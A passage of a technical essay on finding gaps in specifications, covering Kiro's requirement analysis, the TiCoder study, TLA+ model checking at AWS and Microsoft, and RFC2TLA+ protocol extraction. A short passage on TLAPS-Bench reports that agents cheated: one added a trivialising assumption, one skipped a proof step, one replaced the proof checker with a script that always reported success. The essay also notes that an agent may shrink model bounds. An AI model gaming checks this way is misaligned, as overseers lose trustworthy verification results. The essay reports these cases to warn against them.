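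Closing the gap with a rule such as "otherwise, leave the order as it is" would be a mistake, because one of the situations in the gap needs a response. Suppose the team has deleted R3, and an order placed last week is on backorder. When new stock arrives, `available` becomes true but `submitted` stays false, since the customer submitted the order days ago. No rule applies, and the order stays on backorder indefinitely. The solver's formula covers both this order and the idle ones, and the schema has no restocking event that would separate them. The user needs to be asked about the backordered item specifically, because a general question about orders to which nothing is happening would probably get the answer that no rule is necessary.

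Kiro's solver, like the completeness test, doesn't check whether a situation is reachable, although Kiro describes its completeness questions as being about reachable situations. The solver can rule out impossible situations only by using the background assertions. Kiro's engineers consider this the weakest part of the tool. In their evaluation, models were good at formalising what a requirement explicitly states, but worse at supplying unwritten facts that everyone in a business knows, such as that a customer can't cancel an order before submitting it. When such a fact is missing, the solver reports conflicts and gaps in situations that never occur.

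The tool tries to fill in these facts by prompting the model for them several times and keeping those that come up often enough. Frequency is a questionable test because the tool may leave out facts peculiar to one business, which will come up rarely, and may wrongly include facts that hold in most businesses but not in this one. For instance, the model's output might reasonably include the claim that nobody resubmits a cancelled order, which would remove the conflict between R1 and R5 from the results.

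How often the tool finds real gaps or raises false ones is unknown. Neither the launch post nor Kiro's documentation page *Analyze Requirements*, which Amazon last updated on November 17, 2026, gives either rate. Both seem measurable. Testing the tool on requirements with a clause deliberately removed, like the incomplete descriptions that Larbi and colleagues used, would give a detection rate. Counting the questions that users dismiss would give a rough idea of the false alarms, although Amazon also tells users to dismiss a question when they intended the ambiguity. Until somebody publishes such figures, a run that ends without questions is weak evidence that the requirements are complete.

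### Only the user knows the missing rule

A solver can show that no rule applies to a backordered item when stock arrives. But it can't determine whether the shop should ship the item at once, check first that the customer still wants it, or serve another customer first, because that depends on what the owner wants.

Lahiri considers this the central difficulty of specifying software with AI. A failed test can show that a program is wrong, but no comparable test exists for a specification, because the user's intent exists only in the user's head. Only the user can therefore judge whether a specification is correct. Kiro's launch post makes the same point in almost the same words. Lahiri proposes intent formalization, which means translating a user's informal wishes into specifications that a program can check. These range from single tests to complete formal descriptions, and the user confirms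 small, concrete pieces along the way.

Tests that the user accepts can partly replace the user's judgment. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. An empty result always satisfies these requirements, so a function that never finds anything would pass, yet expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong". An automated check exposed the flaw by replacing the correct outputs in tests with wrong ones. The check still depends on tests with the right outputs, which somebody who knows what the function is for has to supply.

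*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), by Fakhoury, Naik, Lahiri and colleagues, provides the best evidence that asking users helps. Their tool, TiCoder, has a model write several candidate programs and several tests for the same request, then asks the user about the test that best divides the candidates. To score a test, TiCoder counts the candidates that pass and the candidates that fail, then divides the smaller count by the larger, so an even split scores 1 and a test that every candidate passes scores 0. It then discards the programs that disagree with the user's answer. Like Kiro's repeated translations, TiCoder turns differences between a model's attempts into questions, so both can miss a problem when all the attempts agree.

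Fifteen people took part in the main study, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri's article calls them all professional developers.) Each did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each one. In every task the assistant had five programs, and the participant had to find the only correct one. The first assistant simply showed all five. The second started by showing two tests and asking whether each should pass. The third showed the inputs of the same tests and asked for the outputs. The second and third assistants then discarded the programs that didn't match the participant's answers.

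| Assistant | Correctness (0–1) | Mean time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 0.40 | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether each test should pass | 0.84 | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for the output of each test | 0.64 | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.84 is statistically significant, but the rise to 0.64 and the differences in time are not. Both question-asking assistants significantly reduced the mental load. The study is small, and its tasks are far simpler than the requirements for a whole feature. The researchers also chose tasks for which the tests would eliminate at least one wrong program, so the result shows how much good questions can help, but a tool might not always find good ones.

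Users in the study also made mistakes about their own intent. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. When the assistant proposed 0, everyone accepted it. When participants had to supply the number themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. A wrong answer eliminates every correct program, and the researchers recommend letting users skip a question.

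This matters for Kiro because it asks the easier kind of question. In the design described in the launch post, each question has two answers. The first always keeps the requirement as it is, and the second changes it in a specific way. Participants in the TiCoder study did best with this kind of choice, but it also makes a plausible wrong answer easy to accept. If neither answer is right, the user has to notice and type a different one, which Kiro allows, according to its documentation.

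### When a model answers for the user

Kiro also lets users hand these questions to a language model, which the launch post calls a critic. This option is attractive to a user who has forty questions to answer.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with a simulated user, a program that answered each question by consulting the benchmark's correct solution. After one yes-or-no question, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct on 82% of MBPP tasks, up from 67%. The researchers call such results an upper bound, because real users sometimes answer wrongly. Kiro's critic is also a simulated user, but it has no correct solution to consult. An ambiguity question arises when the model's translations of a sentence disagree, and a critic that reads only that sentence has no better evidence for choosing between them than the model had.

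The model may have better evidence if it can read more. Existing code might show that the platform hides deleted records everywhere else, and a company policy might require the platform to keep them. A model can reasonably answer such questions, preferably noting where it found the answer. But there may be no document that settles whether to ship a late backorder without asking the customer. Chen and colleagues found that models judge single items better than they list them, but this doesn't help here because the items in that study had a right answer under a stated rule.

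Even an answer from the critic puts the decision in the requirements file, where the user can read it and object. It should also make the result more stable than a vague requirement would, since Yang and colleagues found that unstated requirements are fragile when the model changes. The drawback is that the file then states one choice clearly and doesn't show that there was an alternative. A careful reader might have questioned "remove the record", but has less reason to question a precise rule that hides the record from users and keeps it for auditors. If the file marked which answers came from the critic, the user would at least know which ones to review.

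Language models also rewrite the requirements, translate them, supply the background facts and choose which scenarios to show. When the critic answers the questions, the solver is the only part of the analysis that isn't a language model, and it has no information about what the user wants. If the critic fills the gap in the order system with "otherwise, leave the order as it is", the solver will find no gap on the next run, and last week's order will stay on backorder.

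## Whether the list covers every state the design can reach

The backordered item gets stuck after three ordinary steps: a customer orders it, the shop has none left, and new stock arrives a week later. Kiro's solver examines one situation at a time, so it never follows such a sequence. A model checker does, so it can test for completeness over the reachable states: each must have a rule that applies or be a proper place to stop. For the job queue, a TLA+ author can write this test as an invariant:

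```
Complete == (ENABLED Next) \/ (job = "done")
```

`ENABLED Next` is true in a state if some rule allows a step from it, so the invariant is TLC's deadlock check with an exception for finished jobs. With `claim`, `finish`, `crash` and `expire` in the model, the only state that violates the invariant is QCC, in which the job is queued and both workers have crashed.

### Sensible rules and unlisted states

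A table with a rule in every cell can still lead to QCC. Three job statuses and four events make 12 cells, and an agent could fill each one sensibly. But the states the queue reaches depend on the order in which the rules apply, which the table doesn't show.

Returning a job to the queue when its time runs out is common practice, yet adding `expire` raised the number of reachable states from 6 to 22. The 16 new states are of three kinds:

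- In seven, a worker is still working although the job is back in the queue or already done.
- In four, the job is running and both workers have claimed it.
- In five, nobody is working, at least one worker has crashed, and the job is queued or done.

Checking only that some rule applies in each of these states is a weak test. RWW passes because either worker can finish, although nobody wanted two workers on one job. An engineer could read 22 states and ask what should happen in each, but not 22 million. In practice, the engineer writes down properties the design should have, the checker visits every state, and people read only the runs that break a property.

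### Amazon's designs

The best-known evidence that experienced engineers miss such states comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes four years of work with TLA+ on ten large systems and gives details for six components. Some of the models are in PlusCal, a language closer to ordinary programming that a tool translates into TLA+.

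| Component | Length of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage): network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3: background redistribution of data | 645 lines, PlusCal | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database): replication and group membership | 939 lines, TLA+ | Three bugs, with runs of up to 35 steps |
| EBS (disk storage): volume management | 102 lines, PlusCal | Three bugs |
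| Lock manager: lock-free data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | More confidence, but a liveness bug missed |
| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines, TLA+ | One bug, and an aggressive optimisation verified |

Tim Rath, who created DynamoDB's replication mechanism, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also run long stress tests and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines with eight cores each, found a way for the database to lose data. The data loss occurred only when failures and recoveries interleaved with other processing in a particular order, and the shortest run that showed it had 35 steps.

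Nobody finds a run like that by listing scenarios, because even with only two possible events at each step, there are 34 billion sequences of 35 steps. TLC avoids trying them all because many sequences lead to the same state, which it examines only once. The engineer has to supply the individual events, and TLC combines them. The Amazon models included network errors, disk errors, crashes and restarts, data-centre failures and actions by human operators.

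Other engineers had similar results. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling an algorithm with a known bug, which several reviews had missed and which was found only after months of testing. TLC found it in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed did not work. Michael Deardeuff and Chris Newcombe independently wrote quite different models of another algorithm, and both models exposed the same critical bug, which is some evidence that the results do not depend on one modeller's skill. But the article was written by enthusiasts about their own projects, and it doesn't compare the method with an equal amount of extra review or testing.

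Newcombe and colleagues also report what the method missed. TLC didn't catch the liveness bug in the lock manager because nobody had set it to check liveness. They couldn't tell whether the code matched the verified design, and they couldn't model a system that slows down and stays slow. The job queue's `expire` rule could cause this kind of failure. Overloaded workers miss the time limit, their jobs return to the queue, and other workers start on them, which adds to the load. Each step follows the rules, and the jobs may all finish eventually, but customers can't use the service in the meantime.

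### Amazon's later practice

Amazon Web Services (AWS) found more than 100 TLA+ models in a search of its code repositories, according to slides from the company (2023). But *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with the mathematical notation. AWS therefore also uses P, a language it has developed since 2019. A design in P consists of state machines that send each other messages, which is roughly how most Amazon developers already think of their services.

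The S3 team used P when it changed the service to guarantee that every read returns the latest version of a file. Previously, a read just after a change might return the old one. The P model exposed several design bugs early. In another project, models in P and TLA+ helped engineers cut a distributed commit in the Aurora database from two network round trips to one and a half. Brooker and Desai don't say how long these models took to write or how many bugs each one exposed, so their article is weaker evidence of what checking finds than the 2015 article.

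They do report progress on systems that get stuck in a slow state, which they count among the main causes of cloud outages. AWS now studies such failures with simulations that estimate how a system behaves under load, some built from existing TLA+ and P models.

### A twelve-step fault at Microsoft

In *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023), Andrew Helwer describes his 2017 work on the database behind Azure DNS, Microsoft's cloud service for looking up internet addresses. The database ran on a cluster of five computers, or nodes. One node, the primary, handled all reads and writes, and the others occasionally saved a snapshot of the data. A node fell behind while saving a snapshot, so Helwer designed a lease that would let only one node save at a time. The primary could issue a new lease in three situations: the holder had finished, the lease had expired, or the holder had become the primary.

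The last of these was an optimisation, and it looks harmless because the primary never takes snapshots. TLC found a twelve-step run with three nodes in which it fails:

1. Node 1 is the primary. It grants the lease to node 2 and then crashes.
2. Node 2 reads the grant and concludes that it may take a snapshot.
3. Node 2 becomes the primary, sees that it holds the lease, and grants a new one to node 3.
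4. Node 2 crashes and recovers. It replays the log, but only as far as its own old grant, and again concludes that it may take a snapshot.
5. Node 3 reads the whole log and reaches the same conclusion about itself.

This is the same kind of fault as RWW in the job queue: a rule hands a task to someone new while the previous holder can still act on it. After Helwer removed the optimisation, the model passed. The project took one engineer slightly less than a month, including a few days for the code. Before writing the model, Helwer had worried about two other parts of the design, and neither had much to do with the fault. A reviewer who concentrated on the parts that looked risky might have missed it.

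### How many states a checker has to visit

TLC checked Helwer's design with three nodes, although the real cluster had five. Such limits are usually necessary because the number of states grows quickly. With one job and n workers, the job queue has 3 × 3<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is 177,147 for ten workers. The same reasoning that excluded five of the 27 combinations for two workers excludes 1 + 2<sup>n</sup> for n workers, and all the others are reachable.

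| Workers | Combinations | Reachable states | Reachable states if workers are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 22 | 14 |
| 3 | 81 | 72 | 25 |
| 5 | 729 | 696 | 56 |
| 10 | 177,147 | 176,122 | 186 |
| 20 | 10,460,353,203 | 10,459,304,626 | 671 |

Engineers call this growth "state explosion". It is usually worse in real designs, which also have several jobs, messages in transit between computers, and logs of past events.

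The last column of the table shows the effect of symmetry reduction. RWI and RIW differ only in which worker has the job, so a checker can treat them as one state. It then only needs to record how many workers are idle, working and crashed. The reduction is valid only if the rules treat all workers alike. If a rule offered every job to worker A first, merging the two states could hide a fault.

Symmetry doesn't help with a variable that can grow forever, such as a count of attempts or a log of writes, so the author has to cap it. Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2022), in *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+*, describe a model of a Microsoft database. They explored every state with logs of up to six writes, then ran random simulations of up to 100 steps.

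Another option is to limit the number of steps, which can be risky. A search of the two-worker queue that stopped after five steps would miss only QCC, the one state without a rule.

Random simulation can go much deeper because it follows one run at a time and doesn't try every alternative, but it may miss rare runs. Suppose a simulation of the job queue chooses each possible next step with equal probability. A busy worker is then as likely to crash as to finish, and the queue gets stuck only if every worker crashes before any of them finishes. The probability is 1 in 4 with two workers and 1 in 1,024 with ten, so the smaller model is also better for finding this missing case by simulation.

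### Whether small instances are enough

Engineers who check small models rely on the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most faults show up in small instances. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) provide the main evidence in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems. Three nodes were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, and 90% needed no more than three input events, such as starting a service or writing a file. When a failure needed more than one event, the order of events usually mattered.

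This is consistent with DynamoDB's 35-step run, because Yuan and colleagues counted events that a tester would trigger, while a step in a TLA+ model may be internal, such as a node reading one message. A fault can therefore involve few nodes and still take many steps to appear, which is a reason to explore a small model completely rather than a large one to a fixed depth. However, the sample may underrepresent faults that occur only on large clusters, because it included only failures that developers had confirmed, and those faults are harder to diagnose.

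Individual cases also fit the hypothesis. *Fixing a MongoDB Replication Protocol Bug with TLA+* describes a model that reproduced a database bug with only about 50,000 states, which TLC explored on a laptop in under a minute. In *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* (2023), Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe reproduced the cause of a 28-day outage at Microsoft with one dispatcher, one worker and one write to the Cosmos DB database. The dispatcher stored a job's details and queued the job, but the worker could then look up the details on a server that had not yet received them. Modelling the incident took about one person-day because the team reused its database model. In both cases, though, the engineers already knew that something was wrong and roughly where to look.

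Faults that depend on a threshold are the clearest exceptions. One failure in the study by Yuan and colleagues needed more than 1,024 nodes because it occurred only when the number of connections exceeded an operating system limit. The job queue could have a similar fault on a smaller scale. If it had a rule for what happens after a third worker crashes, a model with two workers would never apply that rule.

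For some designs, checking one size is provably enough to cover every size. *Cutoff Bounds for Consensus Algorithms* (Marić, Sprenger and Basin, 2017) proves this for a class of algorithms that let computers agree on a value despite crashes and lost messages. In these algorithms, a computer acts once it has heard from more than some fraction of the others, such as a half or two-thirds. If d is the least common denominator of the fractions, an algorithm that works for 2d + 1 computers works for any number, so checking five computers is enough for a simple majority and seven for two-thirds. No such method exists for designs in general, because whether a design works at every size is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question for every design.

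Anyone who reports that "TLC found no errors" should therefore also give the number of workers, messages and failures in the model. This is especially important when an agent ran the check, because the agent may have reduced those numbers to make the search finish.

### Proving a design for every size

The alternative is to prove that a property holds for any number of workers. Helwer's *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (August 2026) argues that this option has become much more attractive. Engineers could once expect checking a finite model to give perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort, but automated theorem proving improved greatly over the summer. Helwer notes that proofs about systems rarely require deep mathematics but have many tedious steps, which makes them well suited to automation. An engineer can now pay for a decent chance of getting a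 proof that a program can check, even though no human can follow it.

A proof of an invariant usually uses induction. It shows that the invariant holds at the start, and that no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't. In the job queue with only `claim` and `finish`, the invariant "at most one worker is working" is true in every reachable state, but induction on it fails. The invariant allows QWI, where the job is queued and one worker is working, and from there the other worker could claim the job, so that both are working. The queue never reaches QWI under these two rules, but the induction has to cover every state the invariant allows.

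The remedy is to prove something stronger: at most one worker is working, and if one is, the job is running.

- At the start nobody is working, so the statement holds.
- `claim` requires a queued job, so nobody was working beforehand. Afterwards one worker is working and the job is running.
- `finish` makes the only working worker idle, so nobody is working afterwards.

The argument holds for any number of workers. It also proves that no worker is working while the job is queued, a fact the author had to supply when testing the table for gaps. Adding `expire` to the model makes that fact false, so the proof correctly fails.

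Finding the stronger statement is often the hard part, and agents are getting better at it. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 70 properties to prove about 12 specifications of real systems. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. The agents constantly used model checkers to test candidate invariants, since a counterexample quickly shows what a candidate fails to exclude. The team used the same tools to obtain proofs for several database logging protocols that engineers had model checked heavily but never proved.

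Some agents also cheated. One added an assumption that made the theorem trivially true, another left out the proof of a step it relied on, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues built safeguards against all three. A team that accepts proofs it can't read needs similar safeguards.

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study. It collected 16,459 pairs of a TLA+ specification and a property, and translated them into the language of Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs. An ordinary program produced 5,160 usable translations, and agents proved 3,094 of these. Language models doing the same translation judged 2,851 of the original pairs unprovable. Some of the properties were false, but more often a property depended on an assumption that the specification left unstated, such as one in TLC's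 configuration file. A proof requires someone to write down such an assumption, whereas a finite check can pass without anyone noticing it.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the events in the model. The proof above holds for any number of workers, but it leaves out crashes, so it doesn't show that the queue can get stuck. Once the model includes `crash` and `expire`, TLC finds QCC with just two workers. Adding a plausible event to a small model is therefore often more useful for finding missing cases than extending a result to larger sizes. TLC's deadlock check can also find a stuck state that nobody thought to check for, whereas a proof starts from a stated property.

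A proof about a design also doesn't show that the code follows it. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, proved that in its design any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in 2025, and the company thinks agents could now do more than 95% of the work. The code written afterwards still had a bug that left a transaction unable to pay and crashed a node on the test network. Proofs about code also rely on assumptions about whatever lies outside it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems whose implementations had machine-checked proofs.

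Helwer expects finite model checking to survive mainly as a way to test real programs against a model, and says it will always be valuable to people who want to think clearly about a design. Experience at Category Labs suggests another use for it, looking for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Its engineers found that agents would often spend days trying to prove a false property, yet find a counterexample immediately when asked for one.

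## Whether a model extracted from a document contains everything the document says

A model checker explores only the events in its model. When an agent builds that model from a document, such as a requirements file, a manual or a published standard, comparing the model with the document is one way to look for missing events.

Researchers measure how well a model matches a document with two fractions. Recall is the share of the document's content that appears in the model, so it is 1 when the model contains everything in the document. Precision is the share of the model's content that appears in the document. Suppose a manual for the job queue describes five events, `claim`, `finish`, `crash`, `expire` and `cancel`, and an agent's model contains four, `claim`, `finish`, `expire` and `pause`. Three events, `claim`, `finish` and `expire`, appear in both, so recall is 3/5, or 0.6, and precision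 is 3/4, or 0.75.

Low recall is harder to notice than low precision. A reader who looks up `pause` in the manual and doesn't find it can delete it from the model, but nothing in the model points to the missing `crash` or `cancel`. TLC detects only some omissions. A job queue model without `finish` soon deadlocks because no worker can complete a job, but a model that lacks only `crash` passes.

### Three passes over a standard

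*RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns internet standards, known as RFCs (Requests for Comments), into TLA+ models. RFCs are mostly prose and can run to hundreds of pages, so the pipeline splits each one into segments of 30 sentences. When extracting transitions and invariants, it also retrieves up to three related passages from elsewhere in the document, because a rule may depend on a state defined many pages earlier.

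A language model, GPT-5.1 in the main experiments, goes through the segments three times, extracting first the states, then the transitions between them, and finally the invariants. It calls 22 small tools, such as `add_state` and `add_send_transition`, rather than writing TLA+ itself. An ordinary program checks each call before changing the extracted model. For example, it rejects a transition to an undeclared state and returns an error message. The program rejected 531 of 44,519 calls.

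The paper follows POP3, the protocol with which an email program collects messages from a server:

1. **States.** The RFC describes a client connecting to a server, so the language model creates both parties and the channels between them. A later passage describes a session that enters the AUTHORIZATION state and then the TRANSACTION state. The language model adds both and marks the first as the start.
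2. **Transitions.** The RFC requires the client to issue a USER command. This becomes two transitions, one in which the client sends the message and one in which the server receives it.
3. **Invariants.** The client must identify itself before it can use the mailbox. This becomes an invariant: whenever the server is in TRANSACTION, the variable `authenticated` is true.

During each pass, the pipeline shows the language model what it has extracted so far and asks for anything missing. It repeats this until the language model answers DONE or a limit is reached (20 rounds per segment for transitions). This step aims most directly at completeness, but it relies on the kind of open question that language models answer poorly. Keeping the segments short probably helps. Ding and colleagues tested the pipeline with various parts switched off, but never without these repeated requests, so how much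 the requests add is unknown.

A fixed template then converts the result into TLA+, and TLC checks it. If TLC finds an error, the language model receives the counterexample and has up to three rounds to correct the model or report a fault in the RFC. For SMTP, the protocol for sending email, the language model had written an invariant that required the client and server to finish at the same moment. TLC found a run in which one side had finished while a closing message was still in transit. The standard permits this, so the language model removed the invariant.

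### States are easier to extract than transitions

Ding and colleagues measured recall and precision by comparing their models with human-made ones from the benchmark *PSMBENCH* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It contains reference models of 14 protocols, with 108 states and 297 transitions drawn from 1,580 pages of RFCs. The table gives averages over the 14 protocols, and both methods used GPT-5.1 as the language model.

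| Method | State recall | State precision | Transition recall | Transition precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC2TLA+ | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Method published with the benchmark | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

RFC2TLA+ found nearly every state but missed about one transition in six. RFCs often name their states explicitly, whereas the parts of a transition (its starting state, trigger, action and destination) may be scattered through the text. *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications* (2025) reports the same pattern in mobile-network standards. Five language models each found all 18 states of one protocol, but only 78% to 93% of its 179 transitions. A full list of states is therefore little evidence that no transitions are missing.

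These scores also depend on how the researchers match names, since a state named "Established" in one model may be named "Connected" in another. Shen and colleagues used a program that rates how similar two phrases are in meaning, and accepted any pair rated above 0.5. Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *RFCLLM* that a similar test with a stricter threshold of 0.6 still treated "Connected" and "Disconnected" as the same state.

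Ding and colleagues had a second language model judge the matches instead. They let one extracted transition match several in the reference, which may have raised recall. It is unclear from their paper whether they scored the older method the same way, so that method's disadvantage may be smaller than it appears in the table.

### The human models have gaps too

A transition precision of 0.49 means that about half of the transitions the language model extracted do not match the human-made models. Ding and colleagues argue that many of these transitions are in the RFCs and that the human-made models left them out. The reference model of NNTP, a protocol for reading newsgroups, has 16 transitions and represents a session as a fixed sequence: select a group, select an article, read its headers. The RFC allows these commands in any order. RFC2TLA+ extracted 201 transitions, with a recall of 0.94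 and a precision of 0.20. The POP3 reference model omits two commands, TOP and UIDL.

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, provides the clearest example. To close a TCP connection, each side sends a FIN message, meaning that it has no more data to send, and the other side acknowledges it. A side that has sent its FIN and is waiting for a reply is in the state FIN-WAIT-1. The standard's diagram shows two ways out:

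- If the acknowledgment arrives, the connection moves to FIN-WAIT-2.
- If the other side's FIN arrives, it moves to CLOSING and waits there for the acknowledgment.

One packet can carry both a FIN and the acknowledgment the connection is waiting for. According to the standard's prose, the connection then goes directly to TIME-WAIT, a last pause before it closes, but the reference model has no such transition. If each packet triggers only one transition, a model without this one could move to CLOSING in response to the FIN and wait for an acknowledgment that has already arrived.

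RFC 1122 pointed out this missing arrow in 1989, in a passage reproduced as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *TCP Connection State Diagram*. The current standard, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9293* (2022), still omits the arrow from its diagram but mentions it in a note, and warns that the diagram is "only a summary". In February 2026, the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2026) confirmed another omission. A connection can return from SYN-RECEIVED to LISTEN in two cases, and the diagram showed only one.

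A model copied from the diagram lacks whatever the diagram omits, which may be why the transition is missing from the reference model. Shen and colleagues took that model from earlier research and checked it by hand. For most other protocols, one of them extracted the states and transitions and a second reviewed the result, which is the same weak check as reading an agent's case list. *RFSeek and Ye Shall Find* (2025) describes a tool that links every extracted transition to the passage supporting it and often captures details that appear only in the prose. These links make it easy to check precision, meaning whether the document supports each extracted transition. To check recall, meaning whether any transitions are missing, a reviewer has to go through the document sentence by sentence and look for the transition that represents each one.

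Gaps in the reference also make recall uncertain. Suppose a document describes 25 transitions, the reference has 20 of them, and a language model finds 17 of those 20. The measured recall is 0.85. If the language model also found only one of the five transitions missing from the reference, the true recall is 18 out of 25, or 0.72. If it found all five, the true recall is 22 out of 25, or 0.88.

Even careful readers may disagree about which model is correct. Pacheco, von Hippel and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Attack Synthesis by Extracting Finite State Machines from Protocol Specification Documents*, note that accepted protocol models also draw on expert knowledge that is not in the RFCs. Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru give an example from SCTP, another transport protocol. Under its standard, one side replies with "the same parameters" that it sent earlier, a phrase that readers can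 interpret in two ways. The wrong interpretation lets an attacker hijack the connection. A model built on the wrong interpretation would still include something that corresponds to the sentence, so counting covered sentences would not reveal the error.

### Deleting sentences on purpose

If a document lacks a rule, a faithful model should lack it too, and TLC may then expose the gap. Ding and colleagues tested this by making two faulty versions of each of the 14 RFCs. In one, they deleted sentences describing how the server responds to a client's command, which should cause a deadlock. In the other, they added a path that bypasses a required step, such as logging in, which should violate an invariant. They ran the pipeline three times on each version.

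| Version of the RFC | Expected result | Runs with that result |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | No error | 36 of 42 |
| Server responses deleted | Deadlock | 33 of 42 |
| Bypass added | Invariant violation | 36 of 42 |

Some of the six errors in unmodified RFCs may be genuine gaps. In one run on the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), TLC found a deadlock that occurs because the standard doesn't fully specify what the client should do when the server closes a data connection early.

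The results for individual protocols suggest that repeated runs are worthwhile. Every fault showed up in at least one of its three runs, but six of the 14 unmodified RFCs also produced an error in at least one run. Counting an error only if it appeared in at least two of the three runs would have caught 26 of the 28 faulty documents and flagged none of the originals. This rule is based on the same results, so it needs testing on other documents.

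Ding and colleagues give two reasons for the missed faults. The language model may not extract the faulty behaviour, or it may not extract an invariant strong enough to reject it. TLC needs no invariant to find a deadlock, so the nine missed deadlocks presumably had the first cause. Their example of the first cause is PPP, which connects two computers over a direct link, but their table shows that TLC caught both PPP faults in every run.

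The language model can fill in a response that was deleted from the RFC, so the deletion causes no deadlock. TLC's feedback may encourage this, because when TLC reports a deadlock, the language model has to decide whether it misread the RFC or the RFC is wrong. If it assumes a misreading and adds the missing response, TLC passes the model and the gap in the document goes unreported. The pipeline used 75.6 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on the faulty version of SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls, and 29.4 million on the original. The team attributes the increase to attempts to "fix" the model. TLC still caught the SIP deadlock in all three runs, but a pipeline that rewards models for passing TLC may sometimes remove a fault that came from the document.

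### Protocols the language model has seen before

The language model may also restore a deleted rule from its training data, which contains many descriptions of well-known protocols. Ding and colleagues masked RFC numbers, titles and abbreviations in page headers, but the language model may still recognise a protocol from its structure. In one faulty version of BGP, which routes traffic between networks, each side had to receive a KEEPALIVE message before it could send one, so neither could start. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as the language model, left out this circular rule, and TLC reported no deadlock.

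To reduce the effect of memory, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write standards for three invented protocols. The pipeline detected 16 of 18 faults (89%) in these standards, compared with 69 of 84 (82%) in the real RFCs. Ding and colleagues suggest that results on real RFCs may therefore underestimate the pipeline. The evidence for this is weak because the whole difference comes from the bypasses. The pipeline caught all nine of them, but it found seven of nine deadlocks, almost the same rate as in the real RFCs. The invented documents were also shorter than most of the real ones.

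*RFCLLM* provides more direct evidence about memory. In one task, Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru gave a language model a protocol's current state and an event, and asked for the next state and any resulting actions. They varied what the language model could read before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had these average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Material provided | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
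| RFC passages chosen by a language model | 0.49 |
| RFC passages chosen by an expert | 0.59 |
| A complete table of transitions | 0.95 |

Passages chosen by a language model added almost nothing to what Claude could answer from memory. Claude did very well with the table, so its main difficulty was extracting the rules from the prose. Newer models may be better at this.

A language model probably has higher recall on well-known protocols because it can fill in a standard transition from memory when it overlooks that transition in the text. Memory also makes deliberate changes to those protocols harder to detect. A company's own requirements will not be in the training data, so an agent may miss more of their content than it misses in famous RFCs. Ding and colleagues report only TLC's results, not recall, for the invented protocols.

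### Why another study found a pass rate of 8.6%

Bisharat and colleagues asked 30 language models to write TLA+ specifications from descriptions in ordinary language. In the best of four setups, only 8.6% of runs (56 of 650) passed TLC, while RFC2TLA+ with GPT-5.1 gave the expected result in 83% of runs. The two figures measure different things, because a run on a faulty RFC counts as a success for RFC2TLA+ only if TLC finds the fault. Still, much of the gap seems to come from the feedback the models received and the choice of model.

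The models in Bisharat and colleagues' study wrote TLA+ directly, had one attempt and never saw an error message. Ding and colleagues tested both factors by removing parts of their pipeline and by replacing GPT-5.1:

| Language model | Pipeline | Valid specifications | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Complete | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | No related passages | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | No later corrections, including those from TLC | 93% | 31% |
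| GPT-5.1 | No tools, so it writes TLA+ directly | 48% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | No checks on tool calls | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Complete | 94% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | Complete | 12% | 7% |

Without the tools, GPT-5.1 did about as badly as the models in the other study. The tools and checks mainly keep the specification valid, while the later corrections and related passages help it match the document. The tools did not help Qwen3-235B, which often produced malformed tool calls in long sessions and so rarely completed a valid specification. A version of the same model passed TLC on 12 of 26 tasks in Bisharat and colleagues' study, where it did not need to use tools.

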